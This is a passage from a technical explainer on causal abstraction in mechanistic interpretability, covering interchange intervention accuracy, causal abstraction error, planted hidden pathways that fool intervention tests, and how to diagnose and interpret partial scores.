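| Full model and second simplification | 1.52 | 0.37 |

The KL divergences of the two steps add up to 0.61, but the overall divergence is 1.52. The full model predicts a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, and the final model does so in about 1%. (The paper gives 0.01%, which does not fit the stated probabilities.) Rischel and Weichwald prove that the overall divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the KL divergence of each step is arbitrarily small.

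The Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, works better. Rischel and Weichwald define the error of an abstraction as the largest such distance over all the high-level interventions, and prove that the error of two successive abstractions is at most the sum of their errors (Proposition 2.12). They also discuss errors based on a distance between the variables' values, as Beckers and colleagues use. The same bound holds for those errors if translating never increases a distance, which keeps k at or below 1.

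Failure rates add up too, provided that both steps use matching tests. If the network agrees with the circuit on a test and the circuit agrees with the algorithm, then the network agrees with the algorithm. A failure of the whole therefore requires a failure in at least one step, so

overall failure rate ≤ ε₁ + ε₂

With an IIA of 95% for the first step and 90% for the second, the overall IIA is at least 85%. It can be as high as 95% if the failures overlap and cancel out. If the second score comes from a different test population, we must multiply its failure rate by r. With r = 2, the guaranteed minimum falls to 75%. When the network and the algorithm are both available, comparing them directly avoids this loss.

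The final model can also explain little even when the total error is small. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, point out that merging all the variables into one that has only one possible value gives an error of zero. They propose a separate penalty for lost information. In their example, a model of stress, smoking and lung cancer is reduced to a model of smoking and cancer. The abstraction error is zero, but the information loss on their measure is about 0.44.

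## Checking what agreement on outputs leaves untested

An IIA of 100% means that the network gives the algorithm's answer after every interchange intervention in the test population. The explanation can still be wrong in three ways. An intermediate variable may have different values in the network and the algorithm, neurons outside the alignment may influence the answer, or an intervention may match the algorithm only because it creates activations that no real input produces.

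### Reading intermediate variables after a swap

IIA ignores the sites between the swap and the output. The earlier AND network with hidden neurons h1, r and h2 passes every interchange intervention, although switching off h1, the site for p, can also switch off h2, the site for q. To find such errors, the researcher has to read the other sites after each swap:

1. Run the network on ordinary inputs and record which activations at each site go with which value of its variable.
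2. Swap one variable and let the network compute everything else as usual.
3. Translate the activation at every site that the swap could affect.
4. Count the test as a success only if all the variables agree with the algorithm, including the output.

For swaps of p, the AND network's IIA is 16 out of 16. Two of these tests fail the stricter comparison, which lowers the score to 87.5%. Both use (True, True) as the base and a source in which p is False.

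Step 3 requires translating the activation that results from the swap. In a large network this activation will usually be new, and a decoder trained on ordinary activations may misread it. Another option is to copy the doubtful activation into a fresh run where the answer depends on it. After the failed swap, q is True in the algorithm but h2 is 0 in the network. If each is copied into its own run on (True, False), both runs should give True. But the network adds 1 and 0, gets a sum below its threshold of 1.5, and answers False.

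Neither check adds anything for two sites in the same layer, as in hierarchical equality, because a swap at one cannot affect the other.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) test a different kind of intermediate error. Their system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The faulty explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3, so both give z = 2x + 3. Copying m from another input also gives the same z in both, so IIA cannot detect the error. Setting m to 6 in both reveals it, because the system outputs 9 and the explanation gives 7.

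This test depends on knowing the scale of m in advance. In a neural network, researchers usually assign meanings to activations by running inputs, so they would translate an activation of 2 into the value 3, and the explanation would be correct. Similarly, an algorithm for hierarchical equality could store whether the first pair is unequal, as long as the last step compensated. The error in the AND network is more serious, because no relabelling consistent with the ordinary runs removes it.

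### Overwriting unmapped components

An alignment may leave some neurons out. Setting one of these neurons translates into no intervention on the algorithm, so if such interventions are allowed, they should not change the network's translated state. Standard IIA tests do not include these interventions.

The earlier network with a spare copy of each site has an IIA of 100% for Y1 and for Y2 separately. Each site and its copy store the two objects in a pair, not just whether they are equal, and the alignment leaves both copies unmapped. If we overwrite both copies with their values from a second random input, each copy differs from its site with probability 8/9, because there are nine possible pairs of objects. Both differ with probability 8/9 × 8/9 = 64/81. The network gives the wrong answer whenever both differ, so it fails this test 79.0% of the time.

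The result also depends on which values replace the original ones. In the AND network, the unmapped neuron r is zero on every ordinary input, so copying its value from another input changes nothing. Setting r to 1 on the input (True, True) switches off h2 and changes the answer to False. Random noise can therefore reveal influences that copied values miss. But noise can also disrupt a network that follows the algorithm in every state it normally reaches, so a failure under noise is weaker evidence against the explanation than a failure under copied values.

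Some unmapped neurons should affect the output. In Geiger and colleagues' hand-built network, the neurons after the first hidden layer belong to no site, but they carry the result to the output, so overwriting them should change the answer. A researcher can distinguish such neurons from outside influences by fixing all the sites and varying the input. If a neuron's value stays the same, the sites determine it. In the shortcut network, neuron P fails this check because its value still depends on whether the first two objects are pentagons.

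### Activations that no input produces

Interchange interventions copy values that occur in real runs, but may combine them in ways that no real run does. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the ordinary activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). If the source is at (1, 0) and the base is at (0, 1), copying the first neuron's value from the source into the base gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that some pair of inputs has this effect for almost any shape, except a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also compared ordinary and altered activations for three common methods, including DAS, and found a clear difference for each.

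The difference is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it. It is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway that ordinary inputs never use, like the one in the earlier copying network. In one of their examples, a network distinguishes class A from class B using three hidden units. One of them computes

ReLU(a + b − c − d)

and is zero for every ordinary activation (a, b, c, d) of either class. To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B activation (0, 0, 1, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The normally silent unit rises to 0.5, the other two stay at zero, and the network answers A. The answer is the expected one, but the network never uses this unit to recognise an A.

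The effect can also depend on context. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. After the same intervention, the network outputs A when this value is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. With ordinary activations, it outputs C only when the value is above 1.25. A test set in which the value never exceeded 0.75 would not reveal this difference.

Some unusual activations are worth testing, since the fault in the shortcut network appears only in a state that no input produces. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A hidden pathway undermines a claim about how the network normally works, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output.

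### Detecting and avoiding hidden pathways

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss that pulls each altered activation towards the average of ordinary activations with the same variable values. For example, after a swap that makes Y1 False and leaves Y2 True, the target is the average activation over inputs with an unequal first pair and an equal second pair. In the price-comparison experiment with Alpaca, giving this term a small weight brought the altered activations closer to ordinary ones without lowering the IIA. In a small artificial network, training on this term alone cut the measured distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with an IIA above 99% in both cases. The alignment also transferred better to classes that the search had not used. But the researchers warn that reducing the distance does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

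Later work suggests that distance is a poor guide. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off after an intervention to check whether its success had depended on them.

One task was to continue a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". On this task, distance from ordinary activations was a poor warning sign that a success relied on a planted pathway. In random pairs of one planted-pathway success and one genuine success, the planted-pathway success was further from ordinary activations only 21% to 46% of the time, depending on the model and the type of pathway, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking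 change alter the model's choice, while a genuine success often needs a larger change.

Their own test examines later layers. It limits each neuron there to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears:

hidden-pathway contribution = max(0, preference before − preference after) ÷ typical preference

Preference here means the log odds of the chosen answer over the alternative. When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, this score ranked the wrong-mechanism success higher in 82% to 100% of pairs. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to 39% to 70% in the three larger models. First moving the later activations towards similar ordinary ones raised it to 73% to 85% for most of these models and tasks, but only to 48%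 for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

The results for DAS are more worrying. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. They conclude that a high IIA in such cases is no evidence about the model's natural mechanism. In GPT-2 Small, a penalty for unusual activations in later layers cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. They did not try the penalty on larger models.

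Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods relied heavily on neurons outside their usual ranges. The same check caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases of this kind but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unusual combinations, so reliance on such combinations could be common without anyone noticing. In a restricted search that excluded the genuine DAS direction and the most variable other direction, 49 of 154 successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B relied on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen call these candidates because they cannot confirm which mechanism produced the answers.

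### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues propose a measure that covers unmapped components and values that researchers cannot obtain by copying. Their Causal Abstraction Error (CAE) is the average discrepancy between the two routes:

CAE = average over u and i of D(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)))

D compares a chosen set of high-level variables, which can include intermediate ones. Unlike IIA, the CAE sets variables to any of their possible values, and it often sets several at once. There are two versions:

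- The top-down version draws a high-level intervention, such as "set Y1 to True", and then a random activation that translates into it.
- The bottom-up version draws an activation and translates it upwards.

The top-down and bottom-up errors are zero under the same conditions, but otherwise they can differ. In the two-squares network, the site for Y1 is a single neuron with the values 0, 1 and 2, and every test that sets it to 2 fails. Suppose we set only this site, draw all values with equal probability, and compare outputs. In the top-down version, we draw True half the time and then 2 rather than 1 in half of those cases, so the error is 25%. In the bottom-up version, we draw 2 a third of the time, so the error is 33.3%. Both errors are well above the network's failure rate of 11.1% under IIA.

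The CAE represents all unmapped components with a dummy variable, Φ, which has no equation in the algorithm. When a test includes Φ, the researcher overwrites these components with noise or random values and leaves the algorithm unchanged. Any effect on the compared variables adds to the error. Components that the researcher has declared "internal" are exempt, so she could hide a component's real influence by declaring it internal.

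### Ten systems with agreed explanations

Méloux and colleagues tested the CAE and more than thirty other metrics on ten simulated systems whose correct explanations are known. They aligned each system with its explanation by hand and then broke the explanation, the alignment or the system.

| System | Low-level model | Explanation | One broken version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | Gas law | Density too high for the law |
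| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Population equations | Prey reproduce too fast |
| Heat in one dimension | Diffusing particles | Heat equation | No diffusion |
| Heat in two dimensions | Vibrating lattice | Heat equation | Diffusion ten times too fast |
| Magnet | Atoms with spins | Rigid-lattice model | Coupling doubled |
| Transformer | Compiled network | Program that ranks tokens | Ranks reversed |
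| Gene network | Six cells | One on–off rule | Wrong cells matched |
| Logic circuit | Wires | Two-bit addition | OR instead of XOR |
| Transistor circuit | Voltages | Logic gates | OR instead of XOR |
| 6502 processor | Transistors or gates | Gates or instructions | One bit stuck at zero |

Of the four families of metrics, observational metrics compare outputs on ordinary inputs, functional metrics compare how outputs respond to changes in the inputs, information-theoretic metrics compare what the internal states encode, and causal metrics compare the effects of interventions. After rescaling, a metric had to score at most 0.10 on a valid explanation and at least 0.15 on an invalid one. The metrics based on causal abstraction were best at separating valid explanations from invalid ones and applied to the most systems. Several others gave high errors to valid explanations, and some missed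 many of the invalid ones.

Six further experiments contained subtler faults that ordinary inputs do not reveal. The table shows which faults each measure detected, according to the paper.

| Fault | IIA | CAE without Φ | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An unmapped resource affects the number of prey | No | No | Yes |
| 2. A backup path works only when two unmapped variables differ | No | No | Yes |
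| 3. An intermediate variable has the wrong equation | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The explanation includes a cause that has no effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. The explanation is wrong about a value that no input produces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. The explanation omits the effect of an intermediate variable | No | Yes | Yes |

No metric from the other three families consistently detected all the faults. IIA reportedly detected the faults in experiments 4 and 5, but the paper's equations imply that it should detect those in 4 and 6. In experiment 5, inputs set the intermediate variable only to 0 or 2, and the correct and faulty explanations differ only at 1, so copying values from other inputs should miss the fault. In experiment 6, copying the intermediate variable changes the system's output but not the explanation's prediction, so IIA should detect the fault. Noise or the way the researchers implemented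 IIA may explain the difference, and the total is two out of six either way.

### What thirty interventions can show

In most systems, 30 sampled interventions were enough for the CAE to distinguish a broken explanation from a valid one almost every time. The gas simulation needed more because its results vary more between runs. Including Φ also slowed detection in experiment 5, because disturbing the unmapped variables raised the error of the valid explanation too.

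The comparison used repeated scores for a valid explanation and a broken one. A researcher who studies a real network has only one explanation and does not know whether it is valid. If it passes all 30 random tests, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 10%.

Méloux and colleagues confirm that rare errors take longer to find. They compiled transformers that rank the tokens in sequences of 2 to 15 and gave each a faulty explanation that fails when the first token is the smallest. The first token is the smallest less often in longer sequences, and the number of tests needed to find the error rose in proportion. In general, the number of tests needed to refute an explanation that is wrong on a share p of tests is proportional to 1/p, however large the network is.

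The benchmark is also far from a large language model. Its only neural network is a transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. In the main test, that network ranks three tokens, and the alignment includes only its inputs and outputs, so the test involves no site inside it. In the gas, animal and magnet simulations, the aligned variables are overall measurements such as pressure or the number of prey. Most systems have no unmapped variables for Φ to test, and the paper's appendices are inconsistent about whether the logic circuit has any. The case for including Φ therefore rests mainly on experiments 1 and 2, which Méloux and colleagues designed to require it.

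The CAE would be harder to use on a language model because its top-down version needs a way to generate activations that mean "Y1 is True", whereas IIA only requires copying them from a run. The CAE also takes the alignment as given, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived alignment could still pass.

### Two inputs that are always equal

A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, argues that an explanation can meet the formal conditions and still name the wrong cause. In a simple version of the puzzle, a model has two inputs, x1 and x2, which are always either both 0 or both 1. The model computes h = x1, outputs h and ignores x2. The high-level model copies its single input to an intermediate variable, then copies that variable to the output. We match its input to x2 and its intermediate variable to h.

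Since h equals x2 on both inputs, all the values agree. Setting h to 0 or 1 also has the same effect in both models. The post's definition considers interventions only on intermediate variables, so the high-level model counts as a valid abstraction. But this model implies that x2 causes the output, and on the input (0, 1) it would predict 1 instead of 0. The post's author thinks that a definition by Geiger and colleagues has the same problem.

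One reply pointed out that any such claim depends on the inputs considered. For any explanation and any finite set of inputs, one can construct a model that fits the explanation on those inputs but not on a new one. The author agreed and found this unsurprising, but said the main point was that the explanation misrepresents the mechanism even on the two inputs that occur, and that the failure on (0, 1) is a symptom of this.

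Another commenter wanted to allow explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs if they state the condition, in this case x1 = x2. The author replied that adding the condition would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

The test for unmapped components bears on this disagreement. The alignment leaves out x1, so the explanation implies that changing x1 alone has no effect. Changing it from 0 to 1 on the input (0, 0) changes both h and the output, which refutes the explanation. But this puts the model in the state (1, 0), which never occurs in ordinary use. Someone who accepts only naturally occurring states as evidence cannot tell which input the output depends on.

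## Finding out where the missing percentage comes from

An IIA of 89% means that 11% of the tests failed. The failures can have several causes, but a researcher can often tell them apart because each cause has different observable effects.

| Cause of the failures | Result that points to it |
|---|---|
| The network makes mistakes on the task | It also gets the matching ordinary inputs wrong |
| The site is incomplete | A larger site removes the failures |
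| The algorithm is wrong | Another algorithm does better in the same kind of search |
| The algorithm holds only for some inputs | Swaps among those inputs succeed, including swaps that should change the answer |
| The network mixes several algorithms | A second algorithm accounts for the remaining inputs |
| The swap disturbs the network | Bringing the altered activations closer to ordinary ones removes the failures |

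It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests:

1. Sort the failures by source, base and expected output.
2. Compare them with the network's mistakes on ordinary inputs.
3. Enlarge the site.
4. Try rival algorithms.
5. Test any change on fresh inputs.

### Sorting the failures

The two-squares network, whose later layers misread a first pair of two squares as unequal, answers 72 of the 81 inputs correctly. It passes 5,832 of the 6,561 swaps of Y1, so its task accuracy and its IIA are both 8/9. The table sorts the 729 failed swaps in four ways.

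| Sorted by | Group | Tests | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | True | 3,645 | 6.7% |
| | False | 2,916 | 16.7% |
| Y1 in the source | True | 2,187 | 33.3% |
| | False | 4,374 | 0% |
| First pair of the source | Two squares | 729 | 100% |
| | Anything else | 5,832 | 0% |
| First pair of the base | Any | 6,561 | 11.1% in every group |

Every failure has a source with an equal first pair, so the expected answer depends on the base's second pair. Most second pairs are unequal, so that answer is usually False. This makes the failure rate 2.5 times as high when the answer should be False, which a researcher who sorts by expected output could mistake for a bias towards True.

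Sorting by the source's value of Y1 comes closer to isolating the failures, but a failure rate of 33.3% suggests that the group contains different kinds of cases. Splitting the group by the shapes themselves separates the failures completely. The algorithm's variables may be too coarse to reveal a fault, so she should also sort by input features that the algorithm ignores.

### Comparing failures with ordinary mistakes

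Equal percentages for task accuracy and IIA don't prove that both shortfalls have the same cause. For hierarchical equality, a researcher can check this directly. Each swap of Y1 imitates an ordinary input made of the source's first pair and the base's second pair, so the researcher can run that input without any intervention and see whether the network gets it right.

For all 729 failures in the two-squares network, the matching input begins with two squares, and the network gets that input wrong. These failures are therefore ordinary mistakes that reappear in the swaps. The shortcut network answers the matching input correctly for all 486 of its failures, so none of them is an ordinary mistake.

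When the network gets the matching input right, a researcher can compare its activations on that input with its activations after the swap. In the shortcut network, they differ only at neuron P, which detects two pentagons and kept its value from the base input. P is therefore the neuron missing from the site. In a large network, many neurons will differ slightly, and she would have to set groups of them to their values on the matching input to find out which ones correct the answer.

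The source and base of each failed intervention also help locate a mistake. Suppose a network misread the second pair when it was two squares but handled the first pair correctly. Its task accuracy and its IIA for Y1 would again both be 8/9, but every failure would have a base that ends in two squares. The researcher would have to revise the rule for Y2 but not Y1.

For the two-squares network, the revised rule makes Y1 True if the first two objects are equal and not both squares. The new algorithm gives the same nine wrong answers as the network and passes all 6,561 tests with the same site. It solves only 8/9 of the task, but it describes this network better than the algorithm that solves all of it. Wu and colleagues point out that a network with imperfect task accuracy can still reach an IIA of 100% if the algorithm explains its errors.

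### Enlarging the site

Adding P to the site for Y1, alongside E, makes every swap in the shortcut network succeed, which raises its score to 100%. A larger site would not fix the two-squares network's score, because the later layers would still treat the copied value as unequal.

Bigger sites are not always better, because they can also carry other variables. Finding the right size by trial also takes a lot of compute in a large model. Alpaca has 4,096 activations at each layer and token position, and DAS requires a separate search for each site size.

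Wu and colleagues therefore developed Boundless DAS, which learns the size together with the rotation. After the rotation, each coordinate k has a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = σ((k − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − k)/β)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Coordinates well inside the boundaries b₁ and b₂ have weights near 1, and those well outside have weights near 0. A coordinate with a weight of 0.3 takes 30% of its value from the source and 70% from the base. Gradient descent can move the boundaries because the weights change smoothly. The method sharpens the edges of the site by lowering β during training, then rounds every weight to 0 or 1 before the final test.

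Wu and colleagues used this method on the earlier price task, in which Alpaca has to say whether an amount lies between two limits. They searched seven of the model's 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, and reported the best result from three random starts for each search. Successful sites needed only 5–10% of the coordinates, and the IIA stayed stable as the site shrank. A larger subspace in the same place would therefore probably not recover the ten points missing from the best algorithm's score of 0.90. The variable could still be spread over several tokens or layers.

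### Rival algorithms in Alpaca

The two algorithms that check the price against a limit scored well above the one that stores the midpoint between the limits and the one that stores both limits. This is good evidence for the limit checks at the places searched, but weaker evidence against the other two algorithms, because the limits come before the price in the prompt and the search began at the price. Alpaca could store the limits at earlier tokens and look them up when it reaches the price. Wu and colleagues warn that a failed search doesn't prove that a structure is absent.

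Ordinary mistakes on the task could explain part of the shortfall. Keeping only inputs that Alpaca answered correctly recovered two of the 14 missing points for the algorithm with two limit checks. Mistakes could still account for more than two points, because a swap can create a combination that Alpaca would get wrong even if it answers both original inputs correctly.

Some of the combinations match no ordinary input. Suppose the base price is above both limits and the source price is below both. Copying the check for the lower limit from the source gives the later layers values that mean the price is below the lower limit and above the upper one. No price meets both conditions, so the impossible combination itself could cause a wrong answer here.

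The researchers then tested whether their sites worked in new settings. The first two rows below are for the algorithm that checks only the lower limit, and the other two are for the algorithm that checks both limits.

| Setting | Task accuracy | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Limits used in the search ($5.49 and $8.49) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| New limits ($2.51 and $5.51) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant text before the instruction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
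| Answers "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The scores hardly fell, so the search is unlikely to have just overfitted to peculiarities of the original prompts. In the model with random weights, the IIA dropped to 0% in every one of the same checks, which showed that the sites learned there were spurious.

### Inputs on which every swap succeeds

An algorithm may describe a network perfectly on some inputs and badly on others. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest set of inputs in which swapping between any two succeeds in both directions. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network on such a set, for the swaps tested.

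"Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks" studied BERT on MQNLI, a dataset of artificial sentence pairs where the model must decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. A known algorithm solves the task by first working out how matching phrases are related, for example that "odd idea" implies "idea", and then combining the results. The study tested one such relation at a time. It used 1,000 inputs that the model got right and ran interchange interventions on all 1,000,000 ordered pairs of them, at each of dozens of locations in BERT.

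The best result was for the relation between the objects of the two sentences. At a site in BERT's fourth layer, every swap within a set of 383 of the 1,000 inputs succeeded. For the other relations, the largest sets had between 55 and 214 inputs. An LSTM, an older type of network, got 46% of the test questions right, compared with 88.5% for BERT, and its largest set for any relation had 25 inputs.

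The sets had to include at least one swap that should change the answer. Without this requirement, a site with no effect would be "exact" on two-thirds of the inputs in a network that solves hierarchical equality, because swaps of Y1 among the 54 inputs with an unequal first pair should never change the answer. The requirement rules out such a site, but one swap is a weak condition for a set with 73,153 pairs of different inputs.

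The size of the set is also a poor guide to the IIA. With a set of 383 inputs out of 1,000, the IIA would be only 14.7% if every swap between different inputs failed unless both were in the set. But suppose instead that the inputs fell into 383 groups of two or three, and that the only failures were in one direction between each pair within a group. A set without failures could then include at most one input from each group, so the largest would again have 383 inputs. Only 851 of the million tests would fail, and the IIA would be 99.9%.

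Geiger and colleagues also tried 22 similar algorithms, which left out one or two of the four words that determine the relation, or added another word. Their sets were all smaller, with 88 to 372 inputs. The largest was only 11 inputs smaller, even though its algorithm included a noun from the subject of the first sentence, which should be irrelevant. Geiger and colleagues had also trained BERT on the relations between the phrases, which may have helped to produce the structure they found. Without these extra examples, BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5%.

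### Describing where an algorithm works

A list of inputs on which an algorithm works is more useful if a researcher can say what the inputs have in common. Li and colleagues look for groups of inputs in which interchange interventions succeed in both directions for at least 98% of pairs, so a few failures don't break up a group. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

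One of their tasks gives the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asks who filled a particular container. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right statement and retrieves the name from there. Only 24% of pairs swapped successfully in both directions. The successful group was mainly questions about the first three statements and the last one, while questions about the middle six mostly failed. On unseen inputs, choosing questions by these positions gave an IIA of 90%. Choosing them with a classifier based on features of the model's activations raised it to 98%.

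This is strong evidence that the algorithm works for some positions. If the four positions are equally common, a site with no effect would pass only about a quarter of the swaps among them.

Another result is much weaker, though it looks similar. Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for a site that stores the language spoken in a city. The IIA on new examples was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% within groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. Replacing one English-speaking city's language with another's should leave the answer unchanged, so a site with no effect would also do well within each group. The informative swaps are between cities with different languages, and most of those failed.

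Researchers can also use the groups to improve the algorithm. In the task "(o1 and o2) or o3" described earlier, Li and colleagues began with only a variable for the final answer. The successful group contained the inputs for which "o1 and o2" was false, so the answer depended only on o3. They added a variable for "o1 and o2", repeated the analysis at an earlier site for that variable, and found that this site separated inputs by o1. They conclude that the model computes "o1 and o2" first rather than using the equivalent formula "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)". Searching for a site that stores "o1 or o3" would test this conclusion more directly.

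### Networks that mix several algorithms

If an algorithm fails to describe a model on some inputs, the model may be following a different algorithm on them. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and it solved all 1,000 possible problems. They compared algorithms that store one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total.

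The first four layers had sites for each of the three numbers, but by layer 11 only the total had one. In the layers between, the algorithms that store one number or the sum of two had intermediate scores, which suggests that the layer where the model finishes each addition varies with the input.

The algorithm that stores the total, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, scored 100% in every layer, including the early ones where the network had not yet added anything. In this algorithm, copying the total should always produce the source's answer. Copying a site that carries all three numbers also produces that answer, so the perfect score doesn't show how the network adds.

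Their combined algorithm can use a different variable for different inputs. For example, it could store X + Y when X is at most 3 and Y + Z when X is between 4 and 6, and use the trivial model for the rest. To choose which inputs go with which algorithm, they

1. score each pair of inputs 0, 0.5 or 1 under each algorithm, depending on how many of its two swaps succeed;
2. set a minimum accuracy, such as 95%;
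3. build a set of inputs for each algorithm, starting with those that swap best, and stop before the average falls below the minimum;
4. keep the largest set, remove its inputs and repeat with the other algorithms;
5. leave any remaining inputs to the trivial model.

The strength of a hypothesis is the share of inputs outside the trivial model. A researcher can usually increase it by accepting a lower accuracy. In the two-squares network, the original algorithm covers 72 of the 81 inputs at an accuracy of 100%, 75 at 95%, and all 81 at 88.9%. The three inputs added at 95% all begin with two squares and are just as faulty as the six left out. They are included only because the lower threshold allows some failures.

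For addition, Pîslar and colleagues found that combined algorithms covered more inputs than single ones at layer 7 at accuracies of 90% to 100%, but not at 80%. They found the same pattern at layer 10 of a model trained on 64 logical formulas with two variables. At 100% accuracy, single algorithms covered at most half of the formulas, while some combinations covered 75% and one covered 88%.

The baseline for the logic results is the accuracy that sites with no effect could achieve. One such site passes every swap of X among the 32 formulas in which X is true, which are half of all the formulas. Two such sites can cover 75% if, for instance, one algorithm takes the 32 formulas in which X is true after applying any "not" directly in front of it, and the other takes the 16 remaining formulas in which X itself is true. Only the 88% is clearly above this baseline. The baseline is much lower for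 addition, since only 10% of the problems share any particular value of X.

These scores also cover only swaps between inputs assigned to the same algorithm. If one algorithm is assigned half of the inputs and another a quarter, pairs within the two sets make up 0.5² + 0.25², or 31%, of all pairs. Even if accuracy on those pairs is perfect, the other 69% remain untested.

A network may also use several algorithms on the same input. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied how nine language models retrieve a name from lists of statements such as "Ann loves pie". The models used the statement's position, as in the task with John and the cup, but this became unreliable in the middle of long lists. The models also retrieved "Ann" through the word "pie" and through a direct pointer to the name. A causal model that combines all three mechanisms predicted the models' next-word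 probabilities with 95% agreement. Sorting inputs into separate groups could miss such a mixture, because each group may still involve several mechanisms.

### Revising the algorithm until it fits

A researcher who searches a few failures hard enough will often find something they share. Each test of hierarchical equality involves eight objects, four in the base and four in the source. The table shows the chance that, if the failures are completely random, they all have the same shape in at least one of the eight positions.

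| Number of random failures | Chance of a shared shape |
|---|---|
| 3 | 61% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.04% |

With only three failures, she would probably find an accidental pattern, such as "the source's third object is always a triangle". Adding an exception for such sources would raise her score on the tests she has already run, but not on new ones. If she also considered pairs of shapes, orders and answers, accidental patterns would be even more common.

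The revised rule for the two-squares network doesn't have this problem as long as the claim is only about the 81 inputs, because the researcher has run every swap of Y1. But if she adds a fourth shape, the circle, the rule "equal and not both squares" predicts that the network will treat two circles as equal, while "both triangles or both pentagons" predicts that it will treat them as unequal. The two rules agree on all 6,561 existing tests, so she can only distinguish between them by testing new inputs.

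Revisions can also make an algorithm uninformative. Each exception may assign more inputs to the trivial model, or store more of the source input in a variable, until the algorithm just predicts the answer to the source input. A higher IIA is therefore an improvement only if the algorithm still makes predictions that could fail. A researcher who has excluded inputs should report both the score and the share of inputs that remain.

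The safest procedure is to set some tests aside before looking at any failures, finish the revision, and then run those tests once. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026), which is about learning causal models from experiments, recommends held-out interventions and sample splitting to guard against "adaptive overfitting". The reserved tests should include new kinds of input, such as Wu and colleagues' new price limits, because a sample of the same inputs could not have distinguished the two rules for circles.

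Comparing more rivals does not replace this step. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, only a separate validation phase can reveal that the right model is not among the candidates. The earlier calculation for zero failures applies here, so 60 validation tests have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure if the failure rate is 5%. If a test fails and the researcher revises the algorithm again, she needs 60 new tests, because the first set has influenced the algorithm.

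## Deciding what to claim about the network's algorithm

People who use IIA agree on how to calculate it, but they disagree about what a score such as 92% means. Such a score has at least four interpretations, which support claims of very different strength.

### A count of correct predictions

The most cautious claim is that the algorithm predicted the network's answer in 92% of the tested interventions. This is how Geiger and colleagues define interchange intervention accuracy in *Causal Abstraction*. A reader who rejects the theory of causal abstraction can still repeat the tests and check the number.

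The usual complaint about a claim that covers only the tested pairs is that it is too modest, because researchers search a language model for a site to learn about more than the 2,000 pairs of prompts they happened to test. Stating how the pairs were sampled extends the claim to the population they came from, but not to other inputs. The count of successful interventions also doesn't show how the network reaches its answers, since a map that acts as a lookup table can score just as well.

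### A distance from exact abstraction

Geiger and colleagues argue that a graded notion of faithfulness is more useful in practice than exact abstraction, which either holds or fails. On this reading, a network at 92% is closer to exact abstraction than one at 80%. Once researchers agree on the interventions, the probability of each and the definition of a match, they can compare many algorithms and methods on the same scale and choose a cutoff that suits their purpose.

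The word "distance" can mislead because a network at 92% may need more than a small change to run the algorithm exactly. The counterpart that does run it exactly may share none of the network's equations. Even at 100%, the network may not match the algorithm exactly, because the outputs can match while intermediate values differ.

### Confidence in a stand-in

In their reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues consider an algorithm with 100% interchange intervention accuracy a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the interventions performed. Below 100%, they hold that a higher accuracy gives more confidence in reasoning about the algorithm as a stand-in for the network. Scientists use simplified models in much the same way. For example, the ideal gas law is useful although no real gas obeys it exactly.

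Wu and colleagues set no threshold and judge each score by comparison. They treat the 4% for the MLP direction in GPT-2 as a failure. A direction in the residual stream reaches about 70%, and they take this to be where information about the order of the names is strongest.

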